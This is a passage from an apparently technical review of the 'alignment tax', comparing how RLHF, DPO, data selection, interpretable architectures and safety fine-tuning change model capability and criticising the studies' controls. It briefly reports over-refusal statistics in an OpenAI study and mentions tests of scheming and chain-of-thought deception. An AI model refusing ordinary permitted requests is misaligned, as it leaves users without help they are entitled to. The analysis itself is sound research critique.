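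The same correction can mislead when tests are used to detect a loss rather than rule one out. Among 20 benchmarks with no true loss, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference, so researchers often apply a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold also makes real losses harder to detect, so a developer who corrects for 20 tests can more easily report "no significant losses".

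Selective reporting can turn a real tax into an apparent gain. Suppose a method lowers the true score by 1 point on each of 20 benchmarks, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the five best results, those results will show an average gain of about 1.4 points. Choosing among settings by their test scores has a similar effect. Podstawski reconstructed one study's way of choosing settings and found that it raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and by at most 0.91 points, nearly all of a 1-point margin.

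## What the RLHF studies compared

Most early measurements of the alignment tax were about RLHF, and most used the same model before RLHF as the control. Their results differ on whether RLHF makes a model better or worse, partly because the researchers prompted their models differently.

### Comparisons with base models

Anthropic first tested a milder intervention than RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues put a long prompt of sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each request. They concluded that modest interventions like this did not reduce the performance of large models. The control was a very close match, since it was the same model without the prompt. But the result doesn't carry over to training, because a prompt can't erase what a model has learned.

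Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models got worse on a wide range of language tests. The two largest improved when the prompt contained only the question (zero-shot) and did about the same as before when it also contained worked examples (few-shot). The claim that alignment training helps large models and hurts small ones is based on these results. Because the study had no neutral fine-tuning baseline, it can support a claim about RLHF as a whole but not about harmlessness training alone.

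In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and found losses even in a very large model. RLHF lowered scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF reversed the loss on HellaSwag and much of the loss elsewhere, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. A much stronger KL penalty did not reverse the losses.

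Mixing in eight pretraining examples for every RLHF episode gave InstructGPT data and compute that GPT-3 didn't get. A stricter control would have trained GPT-3 further on the same text, but this probably would have changed the results little, because the final training of the largest InstructGPT took only 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. At most, the comparison shows that much of the lost performance was due to forgetting, which continued training on pretraining text can prevent.

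In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4's exam results before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice questions and the finished model 74.0%. RLHF therefore had little effect on average accuracy, but it harmed calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. On a set of MMLU questions, the average mismatch rose from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4. This is an alignment tax that exam scores don't measure, and it would affect a company that uses those probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

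### When RLHF makes a model easier to prompt

OpenAI left written-answer questions out of the GPT-4 comparison because its method of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The same problem affects many comparisons between RLHF models and base models. RLHF trains a model to answer a question instead of continuing it, so a test without worked examples measures this behaviour as well as knowledge, and can make a loss in capability look like a gain.

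The scores below are invented.

| Model | Question only | Question with worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 64 |
| After RLHF | 62 | 63 |

The performance tax is −12 points if both models get only the question, and 1 point if each gets the prompt that suits it best. Bai and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their large models improved on zero-shot tests but not on few-shot ones. Human judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

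The usual reply is that ease of use is a benefit too. Few people write worked examples before asking a question, and processing the examples takes compute. If a question and its answer come to 200 tokens and the examples add 1,000, the base model has to process six times as many tokens, unless the system can store and reuse its computation for the examples. The 12-point gain therefore has practical value for a company choosing between a base model and an RLHF model.

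A model trained only to be helpful would probably be just as easy to prompt as one also trained to be safe, so ease of use doesn't show that the safety part of RLHF has no alignment tax. Testers can report the tax both with the prompts that users would write and with the best prompt for each model.

### Less varied answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this problem in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by using a model that had already learned the task through supervised fine-tuning as their main control. RLHF helped the model handle unfamiliar kinds of input but made its answers much less varied. When the model summarised the same text several times, the summaries were more alike in wording and meaning. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the variety.

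An accuracy test that takes one answer per question can't detect this loss of variety. The loss matters to people who want a range of ideas and to developers who use a model to write training data. It also makes retries less useful. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 84% of the time. If the second attempt always repeats the first, the figure stays at 60%. Testing both models with several attempts per question would show the difference.

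### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked the tax during training. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on chat conversations, then used a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset for RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers. The control was the chat model before RLHF.

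As the reward rose over ten rounds, scores for translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a test of common sense in the early rounds would have shown a negative tax. The study shows that the whole procedure reduced some skills in a small model. It can't show whether the cause was the behaviour the reward model scored highly or the repeated fine-tuning.

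Training the model on a random answer from each set of 32 would have been a useful control. OpenLLaMA-3B lost skills even though it was trained on its own answers, whereas the models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained this way forgot little.

The main purpose of the study was to find the best way to reduce the tax. Weight averaging sets every parameter of a new model somewhere between its values before and after RLHF:

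θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

If RLHF moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.60, weight averaging with an α of 0.4 sets it to 0.54. Lin and colleagues compared this with stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the parameters or to the model's output probabilities (the KL penalty), and LoRA, which restricts training to a small set of added parameters. All of these reduced the tax but also reduced the reward. Weight averaging had a better trade-off than nearly every alternative. It also had a better trade-off than the KL penalty in a separate test with PPO, the RLHF algorithm used for InstructGPT.

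InstructGPT's method of mixing in pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on common sense and translation. The largest mixture had four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. At 1.6 billion tokens, it was only about 0.1% of the text OpenLLaMA-3B was trained on, so it may have included too few examples of some skills.

Lin and colleagues did not tune the methods equally. They tried only five strengths for each parameter penalty and only four stopping points, but could test weight averaging at any number of strengths. This helps weight averaging reach a better frontier, although a developer using it would have the same advantage.

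They recommend an α of 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without reducing the reward. By their formula, this setting moves the model four-fifths of the way back to its state before RLHF, so it is surprising that the reward didn't fall. Anyone reusing the setting should check which of the two models the 0.2 applies to.

Averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the language scores. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with a different α for each part of the model. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO, this version raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. The results don't include Zephyr before DPO, so they don't show whether DPO caused a loss or, if it did, how much of it the method recovered.

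### Merging during training

Averaging after training can only produce a model somewhere between two finished ones. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead combined the models at every step of training. Their method, OnDARE, randomly drops some of the values in each update and in the changes from earlier instruction training, then adds a tiny fraction of those changes to the update. They applied it to DPO with about 61,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4. The table gives average scores over seven categories, including maths, coding and knowledge.

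| Model | Before DPO | After plain DPO | After DPO with OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.3 |

Plain DPO did not lower the average score for any of the three models, so by this measure there was no alignment tax to reduce. Scores did fall in some categories, though. The smallest model lost 3.3 points on calling software functions, and Qwen1.5-7B lost 3.3 points on a test of keeping to one language. Ordinary weight averaging changed the averages by +0.2, −0.2 and −1.2 compared with plain DPO, perhaps because there was little lost skill to restore.

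OnDARE's lead over plain DPO also depends heavily on one category, a 244-question test of whether the model keeps to one language. For Llama-3-8B, the 6.6-point gain on that test is 16 more correct answers. Without this category, OnDARE's lead is about half a point on each model.

Plain DPO was a strong baseline because Lu and colleagues tried six learning rates for it. If they picked the rate with the best test scores, the lack of a tax is partly a result of that selection. The study supports the claim that well-tuned DPO on these data doesn't have to lower average capability. It doesn't establish that a model can be made safer without lowering its capability, because the preference tests scored answers by GPT-4's preferences and didn't measure whether the model refused harmful requests.

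### Selecting the preference data

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) found a much larger tax with DPO. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues' project, with more than 42,000 pairs for each goal. Their method, BALIGN, keeps the 5% of pairs that seem least risky. It avoids pairs in which the model already strongly favours one answer, one answer is much longer than the other, or the text shares many words with general capability tests.

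The tax was measured against the starting model on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, programming and maths. Alignment gain is the increase in how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer people preferred. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and goal | Tax: all pairs | Tax: random 5% | Tax: BALIGN's 5% | Gain: all pairs | Gain: random 5% | Gain: BALIGN's 5% |
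|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpful | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 3.33 | 1.92 | 3.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 8.67 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 8.06 | 3.46 | 8.37 |

Training on a random 5% of the pairs accounts for 58% to 97% of the drop in the alignment tax between training on all pairs and using BALIGN. Training on all pairs takes 20 times as many steps, so comparing BALIGN only with that baseline would wrongly attribute the entire drop to how BALIGN selects pairs.

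The rest of the drop comes mostly from HumanEval, a small programming test. In the first row, BALIGN's model solved nine more problems than the model trained on random pairs, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points between them. Without HumanEval, BALIGN's advantage over random selection is 0.1 to 0.2 points in all four rows. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, while random selection has no settings to tune.

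BALIGN's clearer benefit is in alignment, where it gained 1.5 to 4.9 points more than random selection with about the same loss of capability. The alignment measure is indirect because it uses the probabilities of existing answers and doesn't test what the model writes.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the content of the pairs affects the tax. Kim and colleagues divided the data into fifths by a risk score, which was high when Llama-3.1-8B already strongly favored one of the two answers. Training on the lowest-risk fifth lowered capability by 0.08 points, and training on the highest-risk fifth lowered it by 3.48. The fifths were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

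DPO on all the pairs lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 5 points in Kim and colleagues' study, while Lu and colleagues found no average loss for the similar Llama-3-8B. The two studies used different tests and training data. The answers in Kim and colleagues' older dataset came from weaker models, so learning to imitate them may well have made Llama worse. Kim and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout, whereas Lu and colleagues searched for a good one. The measured alignment tax of DPO therefore depends heavily on the data and the tuning.

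### OpenAI's compute-matched control

A 2026 OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used a much more closely matched baseline. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The control started from the same model and trained with the same amount of compute on standard data only. The comparison therefore measures what the developer gave up by using 5% of the run for alignment.

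The model trained on beneficial traits scored higher than the control on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. The paper also compares the two models on capability.

| Test | Control | Beneficial-trait model | Performance tax | 95% interval for the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | −4.7 | −7.1 to −2.2 |
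| HMMT (competition maths) | 66.2 | 71.0 | −4.8 | −10.7 to 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | −7.1 | −9.4 to −4.8 |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | −1.2 | −5.9 to 3.5 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence of lower capability. With a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, the first three tests would pass, but instruction following would not, because the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 2.7 points.

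The gains on science and software engineering are too large to be explained by chance variation in the test answers, and they are the best evidence so far for a negative tax from alignment training. But the intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeat runs. It is also unclear why conversations about fairness and medical caution would improve programming by 7 points.

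The capability table also leaves out over-refusal. In everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, though some of the additional refusals may have been appropriate.

Refusals also rose on the alignment tests, from 13.2% to 23.9%. To see whether this explained the better scores, the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered. The beneficial-trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of those tests covered traits it had trained on, and without them the average gain was 0.06. The gain nearly disappeared on tests of scheming and of deception in the chain of thought.

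One experiment in the paper used a weaker control. The researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to see whether their good behaviour would last. The beneficial-trait model lost much less on general alignment tests than the comparison model, but the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

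They also trained a third model on the same conversations as the beneficial-trait model, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This is close to a neutral control because only the reward differs. The beneficial-trait model significantly improved on the standard control in seven of ten alignment and health tests, and the third model did so in none. The paper does not report the third model's capability scores, which would help show whether the gain in programming came from the new conversations or from the reward for beneficial behaviour.

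## What the studies of interpretable models compared

An interpretable-by-design model has an architecture or training method that makes its internal workings easier to read. Studies of these models have reported taxes ranging from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute. The designs with the smallest reported taxes usually let information bypass the readable part of the model, so judging the tax also requires knowing how much of the model people can read.

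### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models whose weights, or connections, are mostly zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore interacts with only a few others, which leaves fewer connections for a person to trace.

The researchers measured the benefit by writing 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as predicting whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the sparse model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level, and they called the remaining part a circuit. They did the same with a dense (ordinary) model that had about the same pretraining loss, and its circuits were about 16 times larger. The sparse circuit for quotation marks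 has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

Because the two models have similar losses, the tax is the difference in compute. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs to train. If the same factor held at that scale, a weight-sparse model trained with that much compute would be about as capable as a dense model trained with 7.6 × 10¹⁹ to 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Gao and colleagues expect better training methods to bring some improvement, but they think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones.

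The benefit of weight sparsity is less certain than the tax. Circuit size is only a proxy for how well people understand a model, and each of the three circuits that the researchers interpreted by hand took about a day's work. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. But a weight-sparse model can be useful even if nobody deploys it, because what researchers learn from it can apply to dense models, whose users would not bear the tax. For example, the circuit for counting brackets suggested that a very long list would cause the model to make mistakes, and such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar capability.

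### Steerling-8B and other companies' models

Guide Labs has reported a much smaller tax. Its *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* called interpretability "a fixed tax" and said readers don't have to choose between capability and transparency. When the company released the base model in February, its *Steerling-8B* (2026) described the model's performance as within range of models trained with 2 to 10 times as much compute. In the later technical report, Madsen and colleagues extended the range to 16 times and put Steerling-8B within about 10% of the other models' average score.

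Steerling-8B scored 51.6, 11% below the 57.8 average of the six models it was compared with. That average includes two older models that Steerling-8B beat. Its score was 23% below that of the best model, OLMo 2. The other models' scores come mostly from their developers' own reports, so the prompts and answer parsing may have differed.

The extra round of training on code and mathematics raised Steerling-8B's GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4. With the earlier score, its average would be 47.3, below LLaMA2's. In a separate test, 10 billion tokens of a maths-heavy mixture raised the GSM8K score to 44.1, so a developer could probably have improved another model's score by a similar amount with less than 1% more training.

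The ranking also changed after Madsen and colleagues fine-tuned Steerling-8B to follow instructions. The base version had been 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek 7B's. On a partly different set of six tests, the instruction-tuned version averaged 33.6, compared with 37.4 for DeepSeek 7B's.

### How the concept module works

The last layer of a language model turns a list of numbers, called the hidden state, into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B's concept module first splits the hidden state h into three parts:

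h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learned by itself. The residual, ε, is what remains after subtracting k and u. Since the last layer only multiplies and adds, each token's score splits exactly into contributions from the individual concepts and the residual.

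Training rewards the model for predicting tokens and identifying the labelled concepts in a passage. It also trains u to capture information that k misses and discourages u and k from carrying the same information.

The three parts always add up to the original hidden state, so the module doesn't have to discard any information. This is probably one reason for its small tax. Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version without the residual, which forced every prediction through the concepts. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36% for the version with the residual. Since guessing scores 25%, dropping the residual removed nearly half of the model's gain over guessing. The two versions had the same size, data and training settings, so this is a well-matched test of the stricter design. Guide Labs kept the residual because of the loss in capability.

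In the finished model, the concepts account for 88% of the prediction by Guide Labs' measure. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts and is calculated from the absolute values of the contributions. Suppose the labelled concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones subtract 9, and the residual adds 1. By this measure, the concepts account for 19/20, or 95%, of the prediction, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. When Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly, which is better evidence that the residual matters little.

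The module's overhead depends on the size of the model, because the number of concepts stays the same. With a network of width d, n labelled concepts and m unlabelled ones, the extra training compute per token is

6 × (2dn + 2dR + Rm)

where R is 256, the size of a compressed representation that saves memory. The table applies this formula to several of the models.

| Parameters in the main network | Extra parameters | Extra compute per training token |
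|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 800% | 191% |
| 87 million | 120% | 52% |
| 401 million | 35% | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 14% | 10% |
| 8 billion | about 4% | about 3% |

A tax measured on the smallest models would therefore say little about an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Guide Labs' own controls

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. All four used the same web text, optimiser, batch size and context length. At each compute budget, which included the module's compute, they tried four to six model sizes and fitted a curve to the results to estimate the lowest loss. This comparison is far better matched than the one in the table of other companies' models.

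One weakness is that every model in every family used the same peak learning rate, 4 × 10⁻⁴. The best rate usually falls as models grow, and the concept module may change it too, so using one rate could favour either the interpretable models or the baselines.

The compute budgets also differ. The controls had budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs, while the interpretable models had 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹, 1.1 × 10²⁰ and 3.09 × 10²⁰. The budgets match at 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹, so the tax there is the difference between the two losses. The budgets near 10²⁰ are close enough for a rough comparison. The paper plots the losses at these points but doesn't state the gap in nats. At budgets this small, the module uses a large share of the compute, so the gap probably overstates the tax for a larger model.

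Guide Labs describes the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, but the listed budgets span a factor of 17 for the controls and 31 for the interpretable models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these models, so any claim about the tax at its size depends on extrapolating the fitted curves far beyond the experiment.

### Why the curves are hard to extend

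In a public summary, Madsen and colleagues write that the curves with and without concepts "run parallel", so the tax stays small and fixed as models grow. The fitted values in the technical report are less consistent with this. A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster with compute.

| Family | Exponent | Fitted loss floor (nats) | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no concepts | −0.060 | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
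| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion, no concepts | −0.053 | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

In both pairs, loss falls faster as compute increases for the model with concepts than for its control. Suppose a next-token model with concepts starts with a loss 3% higher than its control's. Each tenfold increase in compute would narrow that gap by about 2.3 percentage points, so the model with concepts would catch up after a 19-fold increase and then pull ahead. If the curves are taken literally, large models would have a negative tax.

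Madsen and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They explain that the smallest interpretable models are unusually bad because the concept library is too big for them. At the smallest size, the module makes up 89% of the parameters. This raises the smallest models' losses and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The explanation is plausible, and they could test it by shrinking the library in proportion to the model or by leaving the smallest models out of the fit.

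The fitted floors are another reason for caution. Adding a concept module doesn't make the text more predictable, so the floor should stay the same or rise. Instead, it fell from 1.857 to 1.193 for next-token models. A steeper curve tends to go with a lower floor, so the small-model bias probably affects both. The intervals are wide, but they reflect only the scatter of results around the fitted curves, not this bias.

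The strongest evidence for the curves is a prediction about Steerling-8B. A fit to the smaller diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is a fairly good forecast given how far the fit was extrapolated. But it tests only the curve for the interpretable family, because Guide Labs did not train an equally large diffusion model without concepts.

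The control's fitted floor is 2.658 nats, so on that curve a control could beat Steerling-8B by at most 0.06 nats, however much compute it used. That gap is smaller than the 0.11-nat error in the prediction. The interval for the floor runs from 1.95 nats, far below Steerling-8B's loss, to 2.84, above it. The extrapolation therefore can't establish even whether the tax is positive. Steerling-8B was also trained on different data, which adds uncertainty.

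A full-size control would have needed about as many GPU-hours as Steerling-8B's pretraining, which took 161,000. Five smaller controls, each trained at the largest compute budget used for the interpretable models (3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs), would together take about 2% of Steerling-8B's training compute. They would show whether the gap was still closing at a scale where the module's overhead is smaller.

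### The cost of concept labels

The concept module needs text already labeled with concepts. Guide Labs built a system, Atlas, that collected hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into about 33,000 concepts. It then trained an annotator and used it to label more than a trillion tokens. The compute totals in the scaling study exclude this work.

The annotator builds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so labelling takes roughly 1.2 billion FLOPs per token if the annotator processes each token once. Training Steerling-8B took about 56 billion FLOPs per token, so labelling adds about 2% to its training compute. For the interpretable model with a main network of 401 million parameters, labelling adds about 29%. These estimates exclude the compute for building the concept library and training the annotator, which Guide Labs can spread over every model that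 uses the labels.

The labels also bring in information from other models that the controls didn't receive. A useful neutral control would have the same module and the same number of labels, but with the labels shuffled between passages. Comparing this shuffled-label model with the original control would show how much the extra machinery lowers performance, and comparing it with the interpretable model would show how much the meaning of the labels raises or lowers it.

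### Prototype models

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design called PRISM, developed at Harvard and Guide Labs. For each token, PRISM picks the few prototypes most similar to the hidden state and adds them together. Each prototype is a vector that represents a group of similar contexts in the training text. A person can look up the training examples closest to the chosen prototypes to see what the prediction resembles.

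PRISM also keeps a residual, so the last layer receives the full original hidden state. Training penalises a large residual and pulls the prototypes towards real examples. The models had 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average benchmark accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matched dense baselines, and some scored higher.

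Whether 2.5 points is a small loss depends on the tests. If a dense model scores 45% on questions with four choices, it is 20 points above chance, and a loss of 2.5 points is an eighth of that difference. A developer who had set a margin of 2 points in advance could not call the result "no cost".

Ley and colleagues also raised accuracy by about 3 points by adjusting how strongly the prototypes affect the output. This is a useful way to correct a model, but the gain would be evidence of a negative tax only if the dense baselines had a comparable adjustment on the same data.

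### The ParityTransformer

A stricter design has a much higher tax. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, which puts a bottleneck before the MLP in every layer. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. The bottleneck represents its input using a few features from a very large fixed list, and the MLP receives only that representation, with no residual around the bottleneck. The attention part of each layer remains ordinary.

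Storing such a long list for every layer would take too much memory. The ParityTransformer instead calculates each feature's direction from its number in the list. It also searches the list in stages, so it doesn't have to compare the input with every feature.

The researchers trained each ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens, then trained dense models with the same basic architecture until their validation loss was within 1% of the ParityTransformer's. The tax is the additional time the ParityTransformer took to train on the same hardware.

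| ParityTransformer | Tokens needed, relative to dense | Time per token, relative to dense | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two search levels | 6.7× | 1.22× | about 8× |
| 205 million parameters, two search levels | 9.4× | 1.47× | about 14× |
| 205 million parameters, three search levels | 9.4× | 2.06× | about 19× |

Mack and colleagues give a range of 8 to 14 times for models with 1.3 billion parameters, but they measured the factor of 14 on the smaller model. The imperfect match in loss matters little here. On the Chinchilla curve, a 1% difference at this loss corresponds to about 17% more compute, which is small compared with a factor of eight.

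The choice of dense model matters more. The larger control had 1.3 billion parameters but only 3 billion training tokens, or about 2 tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. By the Chinchilla formula, a smaller dense model trained on more text could reach the same loss with about 40% less compute. Against that model, the tax would be closer to 13 times than 8.

In return, the ParityTransformer's features gave better control over its behaviour. In three tests of changing a model's answer by editing its features, it needed fewer edits than a dense model with a sparse autoencoder attached. It did worse on a test of how well another language model could describe each feature's meaning. The dense model had the same loss but far less training. A developer with the ParityTransformer's whole budget could train a much better dense model and still attach an autoencoder to it.

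### Earlier designs

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, which determines how strongly each neuron responds. Their version, SoLU, lets the most active neurons suppress the others. More neurons then seemed to represent recognisable concepts, and human raters confirmed this without knowing which model each neuron came from. SoLU alone made the models perform worse. Adding a normalisation step restored performance to about that of ordinary transformers of the same size, but the researchers suspected that this step also let hidden features back in. The low tax may therefore have come partly from weakening the constraint, as with the residual in Steerling-8B.

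*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gave every word several vectors for different aspects of its meaning. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors, so a person can change its behaviour by editing them. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of a GPT-2-sized transformer with 124 million. This supports the claim that the design can reach that loss, but the Backpack had 37% more parameters. An ordinary transformer with 170 million parameters would probably have done better than both models.

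Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) replace the single number on each connection with a curve that training can reshape and a person can plot. Early results suggested that KANs could be both more readable and more accurate than ordinary networks. *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two kinds of network at either the same number of parameters or the same FLOPs. Ordinary networks did better on machine learning, vision, language and audio tasks, while KANs did better only at representing mathematical formulas.

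Yu and colleagues then replaced the ordinary networks' activation function with the kind of adjustable curve that KANs use. These networks matched or beat the KANs on formulas too, so most of the advantage came from the curves rather than the rest of the KAN design. A survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also cites later work in which larger KANs were slower, less stable to train and less accurate than ordinary networks.

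### Benefits measured against simple baselines

A tax may be acceptable if readable models let people do things that they couldn't do with ordinary ones, but these benefits also need to be measured against a matched baseline. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that changed the models' internal activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts, and a simple method based on average activations was best at detection.

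Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later partly defended autoencoders in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They pointed out that a feature that responds to a concept may have little influence on what the model writes. Choosing features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better, which brought it close to methods trained on labelled examples. Choosing features is a form of tuning, so a fair comparison would require as much effort to improve the prompts.

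Other researchers have questioned the interpretability measures. Mack and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders attached to randomly initialised models scored almost as well on interpretability as those attached to trained models. In a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders with partly random features matched fully trained ones on several standard tests. A method that does no better than a random version of itself may be measuring patterns in the text more than anything the model has learned.

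Guide Labs evaluated Steerling-8B with a test based on *AxBench*. A language model rated the generated text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a concept and from 0 to 2 for its quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
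| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after the extra round of training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced worse text. The extra training, which included practice at responding to steering, raised steering's combined score almost to the level of prompting. But the prompting score comes from the model before that training, which may have improved prompting too. So if a developer only wants a model to write about a particular subject, this test gives little reason to add a concept module. Steering could still be worthwhile where a strong effect matters more than fluent text.

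The practice itself seems to have had little effect on capability. Madsen and colleagues ran a 10-billion-token version of the extra training with and without the practice, and the average score on five benchmarks differed by less than 0.1 points. It is unclear whether the roughly 1.6 billion tokens of steering data replaced other text or were added to it.

Steerling-8B can also show which training passages are similar to its output. It converts its internal state into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and searches an index of the training text. The converter is trained to match the embedding that a separate text-embedding model would give for the same output. A developer could therefore run any model's output through that embedding model and search the same index, without a concept module. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method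 finds similar text and does not show which examples caused the output. Steerling-8B would have to find more useful passages than the direct search does to justify a tax for this feature.

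## What the safety fine-tuning studies compared

Some of the largest reported alignment taxes come from reasoning models. Developers often train these models to reason and then train them to refuse harmful requests, and several studies have found that the safety training undoes much of the reasoning training. The usual control is the reasoning model before safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) still uses this control. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from that model and attributes the whole drop to safety alignment. But as in any before-and-after comparison, some of the drop may come from fine-tuning in general.

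### The original result

*Safety Tax* tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. The researchers fine-tuned each one on either of two safety datasets, making five passes through 1,000 harmful requests. Every DirectRefusal example has the same one-sentence reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples have several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the answer. The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, the main model.

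| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| After short refusals (DirectRefusal) | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| After reasoned answers (SafeChain) | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

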